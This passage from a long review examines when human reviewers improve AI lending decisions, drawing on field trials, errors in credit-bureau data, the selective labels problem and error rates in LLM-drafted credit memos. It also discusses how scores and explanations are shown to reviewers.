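The evidence on algorithm aversion is less convincing. Chen and colleagues infer it when the client had loans from other lenders, a complicated kind of case that AI should handle better, or when the officer asked for documents the AI had already processed. The first sign describes the client rather than the officer's attitude. The second may be what a careful reviewer does with a suspicious file. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made better decisions when encouraged to question recommendations. The link between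 document requests and lower profit shrinks to *−0.20*, well within chance, once Chen and colleagues account for all the other conditions together. One officer did express the attitude, telling the researchers that with over ten years of experience, "we have better judgement than the model".

The researchers take the busiest hours and the days around holidays as signs of mental fatigue. Haste seems at least as likely an explanation, since the officers start at eight and one of the two peaks is from ten to eleven. Each of these effects, combined with the month, the client's industry and the officer's identity, accounts for only 1% to 2.5% of the variation in officers' contributions.

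Until 1 July 2024, the company paid its officers a salary and a bonus without explicitly considering how their loans turned out. From then on, half of their evaluation depended on the number of loans they approved and half on the default rate of their loans from the previous 12 months. After the change, comments on business prospects and family support became better signs of a profitable override, and the losses linked to shared origins and remote areas shrank. But falling behind on approvals, the supposed signs of aversion and, at busy hours, those of fatigue did more harm than before. Being held responsible for defaults may make officers trust their own judgment more, even when they shouldn't.

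This comparison has no control group. At about the same time, the company also separated its loan department from the department that brings in applications. One executive had run both until then, so some of the improvement could come from the separation. The changes in individual conditions also don't show whether the officers' average contribution rose.

### Loans that default in both worlds

Chen and colleagues estimate profit on the AI's terms by assuming that those terms would not have changed a client's chance of default. Miao Liu of Boston College, in a discussion of Chen and colleagues' study (2026), finds this assumption the most troubling. A larger or longer loan can itself cause a default, and a recommendation to refuse a loan presumably indicates a risk of default.

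Suppose the AI recommends refusing a shop owner but suggests lending 100,000 yuan if the officer disagrees. The officer lends her that amount, she stops paying, and the company loses 20,000 yuan. Refusing her would have prevented the loss, but in the calculation the company would have lent the money to another client who repaid just as badly, so the override seems to have cost almost nothing.

Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis using only loans that did not default and found broadly the same patterns. This avoids the uncertainty about defaults, but it also leaves out the loans on which an override could have done the most damage. Their better defence is that the company very rarely loses the money it lends. Its collectors may contact a client's relatives and business associates to shame the client into paying, and they note that China does not allow personal bankruptcy. But generous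 overrides will usually look profitable when a lender nearly always gets its money back, and a lender whose borrowers can go bankrupt could lose heavily on similar overrides.

Unlike most lenders, the company has repayment records for some 11,000 clients its AI would have refused. Liu suggests replacing the estimated profit with actual outcomes, such as days late and the time taken to recover the money. If these clients paid as reliably as those whom the AI and the officer both approved, that would be much stronger evidence for the overrides.

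The study contains no refused applications because Chinese privacy law does not let the company keep them. Chen and colleagues argue that this does no harm, since the AI and the officer agreed in nearly all of these cases. Liu accepts this for the average result but not for soft information. If an officer hears that an applicant has a supportive son, believes it and approves the loan, the officer records that detail. If the officer hears the same story and refuses, the company deletes the case. The surviving records therefore probably make soft information look more valuable than it is. But the study may understate the harm from bad incentives if the missing refusals came mostly from stricter officers. Liu asks how many applicants the AI would have approved but an officer refused. Below 5% he would worry little, but at 20% to 30% he thinks the findings would need stronger caveats.

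### What a refusal hides

Statisticians call the missing outcomes of refused applicants the selective labels problem, a term that *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) applies to lending. Suppose reviewers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of the 600 default. Anywhere from none to all of the other 400 might have defaulted, so the default rate for the whole group could be as low as 3% or as high as 43%. The lender cannot narrow that range from its records without a further assumption.

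The usual assumption, which lenders call reject inference, is that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with similar files. It can be badly wrong when a reviewer knows something that isn't in the file, a problem that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) singles out. Suppose 200 applicants have the same score. After talking to them, an officer approves the 100 who seem sound, of whom 6 default, and refuses the other 100, of whom 20 would have defaulted. Reject inference puts the refused group's default rate at 6% as well, so a lender relying on it would wrongly conclude that the officer had turned away safe customers.

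Kozodoi, Lessmann and Alamgir (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, found that their methods for filling in these missing outcomes improved credit scoring models only modestly. Correcting how a lender evaluates its model helped more. Using the corrected evaluation to decide what share of applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops another way to judge refusals, using differences between reviewers. Suppose a lender assigns applications at random, so that every officer sees the same mix. A strict officer approves 60 in every hundred, and 3 of those default. A lenient one approves 80, and 7 default. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, the extra 20 loans brought 4 defaults, a rate of 20%, which is above the 14% cut-off of the lender in the earlier examples. At €100 each, those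 loans would lose that lender €80, so the strict officer was right to refuse those applicants. The method can't be used to assess applicants whom every officer refuses, and real officers seldom differ only in strictness. It also requires the lender to count each officer's refusals.

### A slider for trade credit

In a randomised trial, a control group shows what lenders would have done with less discretion, so researchers don't have to estimate it. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports such a trial with 428 suppliers that sell goods on credit. The suppliers used Credit2B, a platform whose neural network scores business customers and recommends a credit line for each.

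At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave a random half of the suppliers a slider set to the recommended amount and invited them to move it if they had private information about the customer. The others continued to see only a fixed number. Suppliers in both groups could already depart from the recommendation to some extent, and over the study period, from October 2018 to February 2019, their lending differed from it by 62% on average. The slider increased this gap by 18% relative to the control group. Suppliers with the slider moved credit around, making many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, but did not lend more in total.

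Over the next two months, suppliers with the slider saw a 13% larger fall in the share of credit that customers failed to pay on time. Their customers' Experian credit scores also improved by two to three points more on a 100-point scale. The benefit came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts. For listed companies, and for private ones on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter, the extra discretion made no clear difference. This suggests that people help most when the model has little data, and that such cases become rarer as models use more data sources.

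Where many suppliers competed for a customer, more discretion led to worse payment. Orders grew much more for suppliers with the slider than for the others, by 68%, but the data don't show whether those orders came from the customers they competed for. A reviewer may knowingly accept a worse risk to win business, and a lender that judges overrides only by late payments will count that decision as an error.

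The randomisation makes this the best evidence that overrides can improve credit decisions. But the trial was short and covered a special kind of credit, with no interest and frequent renewals. A payment only days late counted as a default. Costello and colleagues could not observe the slider, so they inferred its use from the amounts lent. They did not register in advance which groups of customers they would compare, although a machine-learning check was meant to guard against choosing groups that differed only by chance. Costello sat on the platform's advisory board.

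### Car loans with and without underwriters

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) reports the opposite result when people were removed from the decision altogether. A large American car lender randomly assigned about two million applications to either human underwriters or an automated system. Among the roughly 140,000 resulting loans, those the system underwrote earned 10.2% more profit (29.1% of the amount lent, against 26.4%). Their default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower, and their interest rate was 0.44 points higher.

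About 41% of the loans were still running, so the researchers had to estimate part of the profit. But among the nearly 19,000 loans whose full term fell within the study, the gap was 2.5 points, close to the overall 2.7. According to the online appendix by Jansen and colleagues, the machine put the risk factors into a regression equation, while the human underwriters used guidelines to sort borrowers into tiers with set interest rates.

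The way the underwriters were paid explains some of their poor results. Indarte (2021), in a discussion of the study, reports that they received an average of about $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay based on how their loans performed. Lenders bid against each other for these contracts through car dealers. If a risky borrower's loan exceeded 125% of the car's value, the lender's rules required an exception and a higher rate, which made the bid less likely to win. Human underwriters approved a noticeably large number of loans just under that limit. After three years, the default rate on such loans was 8 percentage points lower when the machine had underwritten them. An approval target hurt results in a similar way at the Chinese lender.

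The published version of *Rise of the Machines* also reports that people did worse than the machine on complex loans but matched it on simple, low-risk ones. Jansen and colleagues attribute this to limits on how much information a person can process. Indarte points out that complex loans may be easier to manipulate, so the same incentive could explain both findings. She also asks whether the machine would do as well in small-business lending, where soft information matters more.

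The trial compares people with a machine. It doesn't test what happens when people can override the machine's recommendations, so a lender cannot conclude from it that its reviewers make good recommendations worse. By the accuracy condition, even reviewers who would do badly alone can improve a system's results if they accept most of its recommendations and override it where they know better.

Loan officers may judge better than models when conditions change faster than the data. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, compared American car loans on either side of credit score thresholds at which lenders switched to more automated underwriting. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the two kinds of loan performed about equally. Afterwards, the automated ones defaulted more. The human underwriters had cut loan sizes and shortened terms, and Khoei argues that they also gave less weight to credit scores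 inflated by lenders letting people postpone payments. The records behind those scores were genuine, but they no longer predicted repayment in the way the models had learned. Part of the gap may be due to lenders also raising interest rates on automated loans, since higher payments can push borrowers into default. Lenders that used both methods sent only slightly more applications to human underwriters, because they had too few of them to send more.

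None of these studies randomly assigns bank loan officers an AI adviser and follows the loans, but *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (Su, 2025), a registered trial, should do both. It plans to include 200 officers and 5,000 applications, with 100 officers working without AI and 50 using each of two versions of an assistant trained on the bank's past loans. The researchers will record the officer's and the AI's assessments and the final decision, which would let them trace each override. Officers were due to stop using the assistant on 30 September 2026, but the trial runs until September 2027, and the team had published no results by early December 2026. The main outcomes are the approval rate and the performance of approved loans, so this trial too will not show whether refused applicants would have repaid.

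## How the origin of credit data is lost before review

The successful overrides in these studies mostly depended on something the officer learned from the borrower. An officer who doubts the data itself has a harder job, because the facts needed to check it are lost before the data reaches the screen.

Suppose a phone company reports that a customer owes $300, and the customer says she had already cancelled the contract. Her objection, the company's name and the date of the report can all disappear before a reviewer sees her loan application. The table shows where this can happen.

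| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What is easily lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's report | Contract, payments, letters from the customer | Balance, payment status, date | The documents, and why the customer did not pay |
| Bureau's matching | Entries with names, addresses and identity numbers | One file per person | How well each entry matched, and past disputes |
| Data broker or bank feed | Court records, account transactions | Labels such as "bankrupt" or "rent" | The original wording, and what the customer consented to |
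| Computed variable | Several values from different sources | One ratio or grade | Each value's supplier and date, and whether it was a guess |
| Outside score | The whole bureau file | One number | Suppliers, dates and disputes |
| Reviewer's screen | Scores, variables and the lender's rules | A percentage or a colored light | Which record decided the result |

Not every application goes through all six steps, and some lenders keep more information about where the data came from than others. For example, a full American credit report normally names the company behind each account, but a lender that buys only the score does not receive those names.

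### From the supplier to the bureau's file

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency, spent a decade studying the accuracy of credit reports. Its *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) counts roughly 30,000 suppliers, including lenders, debt collectors and public offices, that voluntarily send records to three national bureaus: Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Suppliers generally report once a month, so a debt can appear unpaid for weeks after the customer settles it.

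The bureau then has to work out whose debt it is. The FTC notes that Social Security numbers are often missing or mistyped. Bureaus therefore accept an entry whose number doesn't match if the other details agree closely enough. This keeps many genuine records from being lost, but it can also assign one person's debt to another. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives the example of people with common names in *Consumer Reporting Agencies*. An issue brief by NCLC (2026), a consumer advocacy group, lists these "mixed files" alongside debts left by identity thieves and living people marked as dead. A credit score doesn't show whether the entries behind it matched exactly or only roughly.

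A dispute should add information to the file, but much of that information is lost too. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates the bureaus, described how in its *Consent Order* (2025) against Equifax. Equifax accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. It was processing about 765,000 disputes a month. For most disputes about debts, it reduced the complaint to one or two numeric codes, sometimes with a line of text. The supplier replied with a two-digit code, which Equifax usually accepted without review. Equifax also had no process for checking whether a particular supplier was persistently wrong, and a lawyer in the German case study suspected the same of Schufa.

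When a dispute succeeded, Equifax normally hid the entry but kept a trace of it, so that it could block the entry if a supplier sent it again. In some cases it erased the entry completely and had nothing to check new entries against. Even with a trace, Equifax could block a new entry only if it was almost identical to the old one. If the phone company in the example sold its $300 claim to a debt collector, the collector's report could put the deleted debt back in the file under a new name.

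How often deleted entries return is uncertain. The FTC rechecked the reports of 202 consumers a year after the bureaus had corrected them and found that a deleted item had come back for only two. The CFPB's findings cover a later period, from at least October 2017, and do not include a rate.

The bureaus' records do not reliably show whether a consumer has disputed an entry. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) covers complaints from January 2024 to June 2025. About 90% of the people complaining about an error said they had already raised it with the bureau. Experian confirmed an earlier dispute at that rate or higher, but Equifax did so in only about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. Some of these consumers may be mistaken, but such large differences between companies that do the same work suggest that they record disputes differently. A lender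 therefore cannot assume that an entry with no recorded dispute is uncontested.

### Labels, guesses and computed variables

Some data reaches the lender through firms that had no dealings with the borrower. Equifax got its bankruptcy records from an outside vendor and, according to the CFPB, did not meaningfully audit them. If a consumer sent documents that contradicted the vendor's records, Equifax's procedures did not have staff look up the case in the federal courts' inexpensive online records.

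Bank-transaction feeds come directly from the applicant's account, but someone or something still has to decide whether an entry such as "Transfer from Alice" is rent, a gift or a loan. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu et al., 2026) tested seven language models on this kind of work. Its 188 test cases were based on 47 questions that users had asked a mortgage chatbot, and used artificial bank statements modelled on 300 real ones. The best model scored 80.8 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed items and wrongly included ones. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the score matters less than the kinds of mistakes the models made.

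The researchers read that model's 36 wrong answers to questions about lists of transactions. In a third of them, the model had miscategorized a transaction, such as by treating a personal loan as a "buy now, pay later" purchase. In others, it assumed every wire transfer was international. The mistakes were also consistent. After getting a question wrong with one set of documents, the model was 10.7 times as likely to get it wrong with a second set as it was after getting it right. A lender that runs the software twice and compares the answers will therefore miss most of these errors.

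A label can also become a hidden stand-in for a protected trait. Toles and colleagues added deposits from senders with English or non-English names to the statements and asked models which deposits could be of foreign origin. On average, the models picked out 15.7% of the deposits from senders with English personal names and 74.0% of those from senders with non-English ones. Four of the seven models flagged every Arabic, Hindi and Chinese name written in its own script. Yet the descriptions marked all the deposits as ACH credits, and American banks use the ACH network mainly for domestic transfers. The words "could be" invite guessing. But if a lender built a variable called "foreign deposits" from such answers, the variable would partly count how many people with non-English names had paid the applicant, and a reviewer would see only the neutral label.

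The record of what an applicant consented to is just as easy to lose. An applicant may let a lender read her account to confirm her income, and the lender may also store labels derived from the same transactions. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish seven states of information: collected, retrieved, transformed, inferred, generated, remembered and acted upon. They argue that each state changes the questions about provenance and legal basis. If the lender keeps the label "pays rent late" without the terms of the permission, nobody can later tell whether the lender may use that label for another loan.

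Missing values create another problem, because software often fills them in. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit model from a public set of 32,581 consumer loan applications. The interest rate was missing from 9.56% of these and the length of employment from 2.75%. The researchers estimated each missing value from the five most similar applicants, which is a sensible method, but none of the model's 17 input columns marked which values were estimates. They also capped implausible values, reducing a maximum age of 144 to 100 and a maximum job length of 123 years to 50. Capping keeps a typing error from distorting the model, but it also makes an obvious error look like an unusual but possible value.

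Combining variables can hide the source of data even if every value is right. In Pratama and Tseng's simplest model, an earlier default on the bureau's file was one of the strongest warning signs. In their best model it ranked 16th out of 17, because that model relied on a loan grade from A to G that, they say, already reflected the borrower's bureau history. They point out that a list of the model's main reasons would leave out the earlier default even though it influenced the result through the grade. They don't document how the lender set its grades, but lenders commonly use bureau history to do so.

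An outside score replaces the whole file with one number, which can be wrong even if the file is right. The CFPB's case summary, *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, says that Equifax sold wrong scores and ready-made variables after it introduced "test code" into a live scoring system. The Paypers' *CFPB directs Equifax to pay USD 15 million for credit reporting errors* reports that hundreds of thousands of people had wrong scores. The fault arose in the calculation, so lineage might have revealed it, but a lender could not have found it by tracing each record's provenance to its supplier.

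The lender's own model then reduces all this data to one figure, so the reviewer sees the same 17% risk of default whether it reflects last week's court judgment or an estimate from five strangers.

### How often credit reports are wrong

The FTC's 2012 study is still the usual reference for error rates in credit reports. In it, 1,001 randomly selected consumers reviewed their reports from all three bureaus with a research assistant and were encouraged to dispute any error that might affect their credit standing.

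| Result | Consumers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one potentially important error | 262 | 26% |
| Had a report changed after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Had a score change as a result | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier for car loans | 52 | 5% |

These figures are percentages of people, each of whom has up to three reports. About 2.2% of individual reports had an error serious enough to affect the price of a loan. A lender that buys one report per applicant should use this lower figure, and one that buys all three should use the higher one.

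The study counts an error as confirmed if the bureau changed the report, but a bureau can leave a real error in place or delete a correct entry. The FTC later interviewed 121 people whose disputes had left at least one item unchanged. Of these, 37 now accepted that the bureau had been right, and 84 still believed that something was wrong. The study also provides very little information about errors in the applicant's favor, because few people will dispute a report that leaves out one of their defaults. Those errors are usually more expensive for the lender.

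More recent figures are less reliable. Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup Improving the Accuracy of Credit Reports* (2024) found that 44% of people who checked their reports noticed at least one error, with 34% finding errors in personal information and 27% in debts. Money Talks News' *Credit report errors are more common than you might think* adds that the survey was not nationally representative and that only about 3,200 of the 4,300 participants managed to open their reports. Participants identified the errors themselves, so the 44% is more comparable to the FTC's 26% than to its 21%, and it includes errors that would not affect a loan. A wrong name or address can still cause harm, though, because bureaus use these details to match debts to people.

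Complaints have risen much faster than the error rate plausibly could have. *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026), by the American law firm Orrick, gives a total of 6.6 million for the year, of which about 5.8 million concerned credit or consumer reporting. But the CFPB attributes part of the growth to credit repair companies, social media advice and people who file several complaints at once, and says that AI agents complicate matters further. Complaint outcomes are no better as a measure of errors. ProPublica found that by October 2025 TransUnion was resolving complaints in consumers' favor about half as often as before the summer, and its files seem unlikely to have become so much more accurate in a few months.

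### One record counted twice

Losing track of where data came from can cause an error even if every record is correct, because a lender may count the same record twice.

Suppose 5% of applicants of a certain kind default, so the odds of default are 5 to 95, or 1/19. One of these applicants has two warning signs: an unpaid debt on her bureau file and a low outside score. Each sign is four times as common among people who default as among people who repay, so each one by itself multiplies the odds by 4. If the lender treats them as independent, it calculates

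odds = 1/19 × 4 × 4 = 16/19,

which is a risk of 16/35, or about 46%.

But the score may be low only because of that debt, in which case it adds no information. The odds are then 4/19 and the risk is 4/23, or about 17%. If the bureau has attached someone else's debt to her file, neither sign is evidence about her, and her risk is still 5%.

The general rule is that the second sign *B* should multiply the odds by

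P(*B* | *A*, default) / P(*B* | *A*, repayment),

where *A* is the first sign. This compares how common *B* is among defaulters and repayers who all have *A* already. If *B* follows automatically from *A*, both probabilities are 1 and so is the ratio. If the signs overlap only partly, the ratio might be 2, which gives a risk of about 30%.

The lender in the earlier examples refuses applicants whose risk is above about 14%, so its system would recommend refusal at either 46% or 17%. But the two figures can lead a reviewer to different decisions. Suppose the applicant offers an explanation that reduces her odds of default by a third. If her risk started at 17%, it would fall to 12% and approving her would be profitable, but if it started at 46%, it would fall only to 36% and the reviewer would still refuse her.

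Doubt about whose debt it is matters as much. If the reviewer thinks there is a one in four chance that the debt belongs to someone else, the applicant's risk is a quarter of 5% plus three quarters of 17%, or about 14%, right at the cut-off. A reviewer who doesn't know that both signs come from one entry can't make either correction.

A model trained on past loans will often avoid double counting, because it learns that the two signs usually appear together. Pratama and Tseng's model did something similar, relying on the loan grade and giving almost no weight to the earlier default. The danger is greater if a lender adds up points from scores that different companies built separately, or if a reviewer treats the debt, the low score and the recommendation to refuse as three separate reasons to say no. Training doesn't help much if the duplication is an error in the data. According to The Paypers,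 Equifax reported the same accounts more than once for over 50,000 consumers, and a model would count the duplicates as additional debts.

### AI-drafted credit memos

A credit memo is the written case for a business loan. PYMNTS reports that banks often let AI draft these memos without updating their own rules. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes a pilot at a global bank in which an analyst uploads the borrower's filings, brokers' research and the bank's own tables of the borrower's accounts. The system drafts one of the memo's 13 sections, with citations, and the analyst edits the draft.

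Systems like this typically search the documents for relevant passages and add them to the language model's input. The model then writes new sentences based on both its input and its training. In the simplest designs, it writes the citations the same way, and nothing guarantees that a claim came from the passage cited beside it.

Suppose a furniture maker's filing shows that sales fell by 4%. A news story mentions that the company has won a hotel contract, and a banker's note records the owner's hope that this contract will make up for the lost sales. The draft memo might say that sales fell by 4% but that a new hotel contract should make up the difference, and cite the filing. The 4% is correct, but the memo turns the owner's hope into a forecast without saying whose it is, and the citation makes it look like part of the company's official accounts. If the bank saves this memo and the system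 retrieves it a year later, the source for the forecast will be the bank's own memo.

A model can also invent a source. In an example from *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), a researcher asked GPT-4.1 for academic papers about a marketing method. The model gave a complete reference, with authors, journal and page numbers, to an article that doesn't exist, apparently by combining parts of real ones. Limiting a model to uploaded documents should make this rarer, but it can still cite the wrong one.

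In the bank's pilot, graders found that 1.6% of the sentences drafted with Gemini 2.5 had no support in the permitted documents, compared with 3.2% for Llama 4. They judged 88% of Gemini's citations good and 76% of Llama's. But the citation test was lenient, because a citation passed if any part of the cited passage appeared in the paragraph. The citation to the furniture maker's filing would have passed because of the 4% figure alone. The pilot did not measure how many claims lacked a citation they needed, and the bank kept no record of sample sizes. Ali and colleagues suspect, but have not yet tested, that reviewers catch fewer than 70% of the errors in fluent, well-cited drafts, and that this share falls as drafts improve. That would fit the way attention declines when errors are rare.

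Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*. They had four AI systems write 1,440 memos about 30 public companies using only official company documents, then used software to check 77,272 claims against those documents. The memos were for investors, but a credit memo about a listed company would use much of the same material.

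| System | Claims per memo | Contradicted by the documents | Impossible to settle from the documents | Memos with at least one contradicted claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 63 | 1.8% | 5.2% | 37% |
| Claude | 50 | 1.3% | 10.6% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 48 | 1.2% | 7.9% | 40% |
| Qwen | 53 | 1.2% | 6.7% | 41% |

A low error rate per claim can still leave a large share of memos with errors because each memo contains many claims. If a share *p* of claims is wrong and the errors fall at random, the chance that a memo with *n* claims has at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This formula gives 43% for DeepSeek, close to the 40% that Luo and colleagues found, but 68% for Codex, far above the actual 37%. The Codex estimate is too high because its errors were clustered, with about three in each affected memo. A reviewer who finds one error in a Codex memo therefore has good reason to look for more.

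Claims that the documents could neither confirm nor contradict are a better measure of lost origins than contradicted claims, and were between three and eight times as common. Some may be true, but a reviewer would have no source to check them against.

An investment practitioner also read some of the memos and found recurring mistakes. Some memos presented later events as established facts, took a figure from the neighboring row of a table, or confused operating cash flow with free cash flow, which is the cash left after investment. Confusing the two could make a borrower seem able to carry more debt than it can. Codex also wrongly stated 132 times that a company had not disclosed a figure, which in a credit memo would make an open borrower look evasive.

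People reviewed 200 of the claims that the software had marked as contradicted and agreed with 94% of those verdicts. They also reviewed a sample of the claims it had marked as supported, but those results are blank in the preprint, so the number of errors the software missed is unknown.

Language models can misreport both a company's accounts and the reasons for a credit score. Pratama and Tseng gave a small model the main factors behind the 94% default risk of an applicant who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount. The model wrote that the applicant's income, age and reason for borrowing raised the risk, when all three had lowered it, and it didn't mention the main factor, the size of the loan. This is one case with a model far smaller than those in the other tests, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen. But the text was fluent, and a reviewer who had only the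 text could not have noticed the mistake.

### Secret, unrecorded and undisplayed sources

A reviewer who can't find out where an item came from may be in one of three situations, and each calls for a different response from the lender.

The source may be secret, meaning someone knows it but won't reveal it. Schufa, for example, does not disclose its individual suppliers. A reviewer can do little about this except ask the applicant for documents. The lender can negotiate for the information when it buys the data, or buy from someone else. A regulator or court may be able to order disclosure.

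In other cases, nobody recorded the source, so no contract or court order can recover it. This is true of the entries Equifax erased without a trace and of an estimated interest rate that no one marked as an estimate. The lender has to obtain the fact again, give it less weight, or leave it out. It also has to start keeping records for future applications.

The source may also be on record but not shown to the reviewer. The name of the phone company may be in the credit report that the lender bought, while the reviewer sees only a red light. This is usually the easiest of the three problems to fix, although the lender still has to decide how much to show on the screen.

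An outsider can easily confuse a source that a bureau keeps secret with one it never recorded. When the CFPB examined complaints from 2024 and the first half of 2025, only Equifax had documented any errors by suppliers. Experian and TransUnion may have found none, or they may have found some and not recorded them. Similarly, a lender that asks a bureau about a supplier and gets no answer may spend months negotiating for a record that the bureau never kept.

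## What the reviewer sees: scores, explanations and sources

A lender that knows where its data came from still has to decide what to show the reviewer. It can show an exact score or a colored light, add the system's reasons, and name the source of each record. Researchers have tested scores and reasons with professional lenders but have done very little work on sources.

### Reasons that expose a mistake

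*The Power of Disagreement*, by Tian Lu, Hongchang Wang and Yingjie Zhang, reports the field experiment that Arizona State University described. Evaluators assessed loan applications together with an algorithm under four arrangements, which varied whether they had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. According to *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's summary of his research, each evaluator first decided alone, then received the recommendation and made a final decision.

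The final decisions were better than both the evaluators' own and the algorithm's. People assisted by an algorithm don't usually outperform it. Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the 85% system did worse than that system, and the bankers in the Joint Research Centre experiment also did worse than their algorithm.

Lu told Arizona State University that showing the reasons made overrides more selective without substantially raising the rate of disagreement. In the earlier example, only 15 of 34 overrides were right, and review lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 94.6%. If 25 of them had been right, accuracy would have risen to 96.6%, but a manager who tracked only the override rate would have noticed no difference.

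The useful overrides came mostly from cases where the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other or the file. Suppose a system recommends refusing a taxi driver, mainly because of a low income and unusually large deposits. A reviewer who notices that these reasons fit badly together may open the bank statement, which they would have no particular reason to do if they saw only the refusal. They may then find that the deposits are fares, which the software has labeled as transfers between the driver's own accounts.

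Evaluators disagreed with the algorithm more when their way of deciding differed from its own, but this did not improve results, and too much disagreement made them worse. The better overrides reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing approvals that ended in default. Lu gives the direction of these changes but not their size, so it is unclear from his account whether they would cover the cost of the evaluators' time.

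Showing reasons can also do harm. According to Lu's summary, it made the collaboration less valuable when evaluators had limited information and more valuable when they had rich information. The published abstract includes only the more general finding that the value varied across the four arrangements. A likely explanation is that a reviewer with few facts can't test a reason, so the reason only makes the recommendation more persuasive.

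Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found a similar pattern in a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators who had only a large volume of information, or only the machine's explanations, did not improve on the machine's results. Evaluators who had both significantly reduced the default rate compared with the machine alone, and narrowed gender gaps. Lu and Zhang think the combination made evaluators reconsider the case and connect newly displayed facts with others they had overlooked. The two trials share two authors and vary the same two things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams. But Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, also found that contextual information about the case improved radiologists' performance on average, while AI predictions did not.

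Lu and Zhang suggest leaving borderline cases to the machine and giving people the cases whose features form no clear pattern. The German banks' traffic-light system does nearly the opposite, because it sends unclear results to an analyst. Some of these applicants may have average income and debts, and a person can do little to improve their middling scores.

Liu (2022), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, found that loan officers could process only a few of the useful hard facts that a machine-learning model identified. The officers concentrated on striking ones, such as large jumps in cash flow, and used them as red flags to decide where to collect more soft information. A list of reasons on a screen probably directs attention in the same way, so it can lead a reviewer to a good question or distract them from one.

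Sometimes extra detail has no effect. *Guided By AI* (2024) tested people who explored data with the help of AI suggestions. Giving people more information about the suggestions did not change how often they used them or how often they relied on them too much.

### Why one cut-off can beat an exact score

A lender can also improve decisions by showing the reviewer less information. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proposes replacing the exact score, which gives the chance of repayment, with a message that it is above or below a chosen threshold.

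Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that a reviewer who weighs all the evidence correctly should see the exact score. Hiding it makes sense only if reviewers weigh evidence badly, for instance by counting the same facts twice.

Suppose that half of all applicants repay and that a reviewer should approve anyone more likely than not to do so. The system has read the whole file and puts one applicant's chance of repayment at 60%, which is odds of 3 to 2. The reviewer reads the same file less favorably, at odds of 1 to 2. Since the score already takes the file into account, 60% is still the best estimate. But a reviewer who treats the two readings as independent multiplies them:

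3/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

This is about a 43% chance of repayment, so the reviewer refuses. Now suppose the screen shows only "above 50%", and that 80% of applicants with this message repay. Their odds are 4 to 1, so the reviewer calculates 4 × 1/2 = 2, a 67% chance, and approves. The estimate is higher because the message groups the borderline applicant with stronger ones.

Hiding the score can hurt those better applicants. A reviewer who sees an exact score of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, still approves the applicant after a very unfavorable reading of 1 to 5, because the odds fall to 19/5, a 79% chance. With the message alone, the same reviewer gets odds of 4/5, a 44% chance, and refuses a very good borrower. Hiding the score is worthwhile only if it prevents more mistakes than it causes.

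Dreyfuss and Hoong set the threshold at the point where someone who knew only the score would start to approve. For the lender in the earlier examples, that is its usual cut-off, a repayment chance of about 86%. They prove that this threshold is close to the best one if moving it slightly doesn't greatly change when reviewers follow the message, and if the cases in which they follow it are typical of all cases. A lender has less reason to be confident that those cases are typical if its reviewers have information the system lacks.

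The researchers tested the idea in October and November 2024 on 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. The specialists judged simplified versions of real applications to the lender Home Credit, and the researchers knew which applicants had repaid. Each specialist decided ten cases with each of five displays, in random order, and earned ten cents for every correct decision. Because wrong approvals and wrong refusals cost the same, the predicted best threshold was 50%.

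| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 67.8% |
| Application and exact score | 69.8% |
| Application and "above" or "below" 30% | 68.8% |
| Application and "above" or "below" 50% | 73.8% |
| Application and "above" or "below" 70% | 66.6% |

Approving everybody would have been right 66% of the time. Specialists did not clearly do better with the exact score, or with thresholds of 30% or 70%, than with no AI. They did better with the 50% threshold than with any other display, and were about three seconds faster per case than with the exact score. The improvement came mainly from refusing fewer applicants who would have repaid. When Dreyfuss and Hoong compared decisions on the same applications, the 50% threshold's advantage over the exact score shrank from 4.0 to 2.9 percentage points but was still unlikely to be due to chance.

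The trial is good evidence that the position of a cut-off matters, and a bank that sets its red and green bands by habit may benefit little from them. But the trial tested a single cut-off, so it doesn't show that three colors work better than a score. American mortgage lenders receive similar bands, including "Refer" for cases that need a closer look, from the automated systems of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored mortgage companies.

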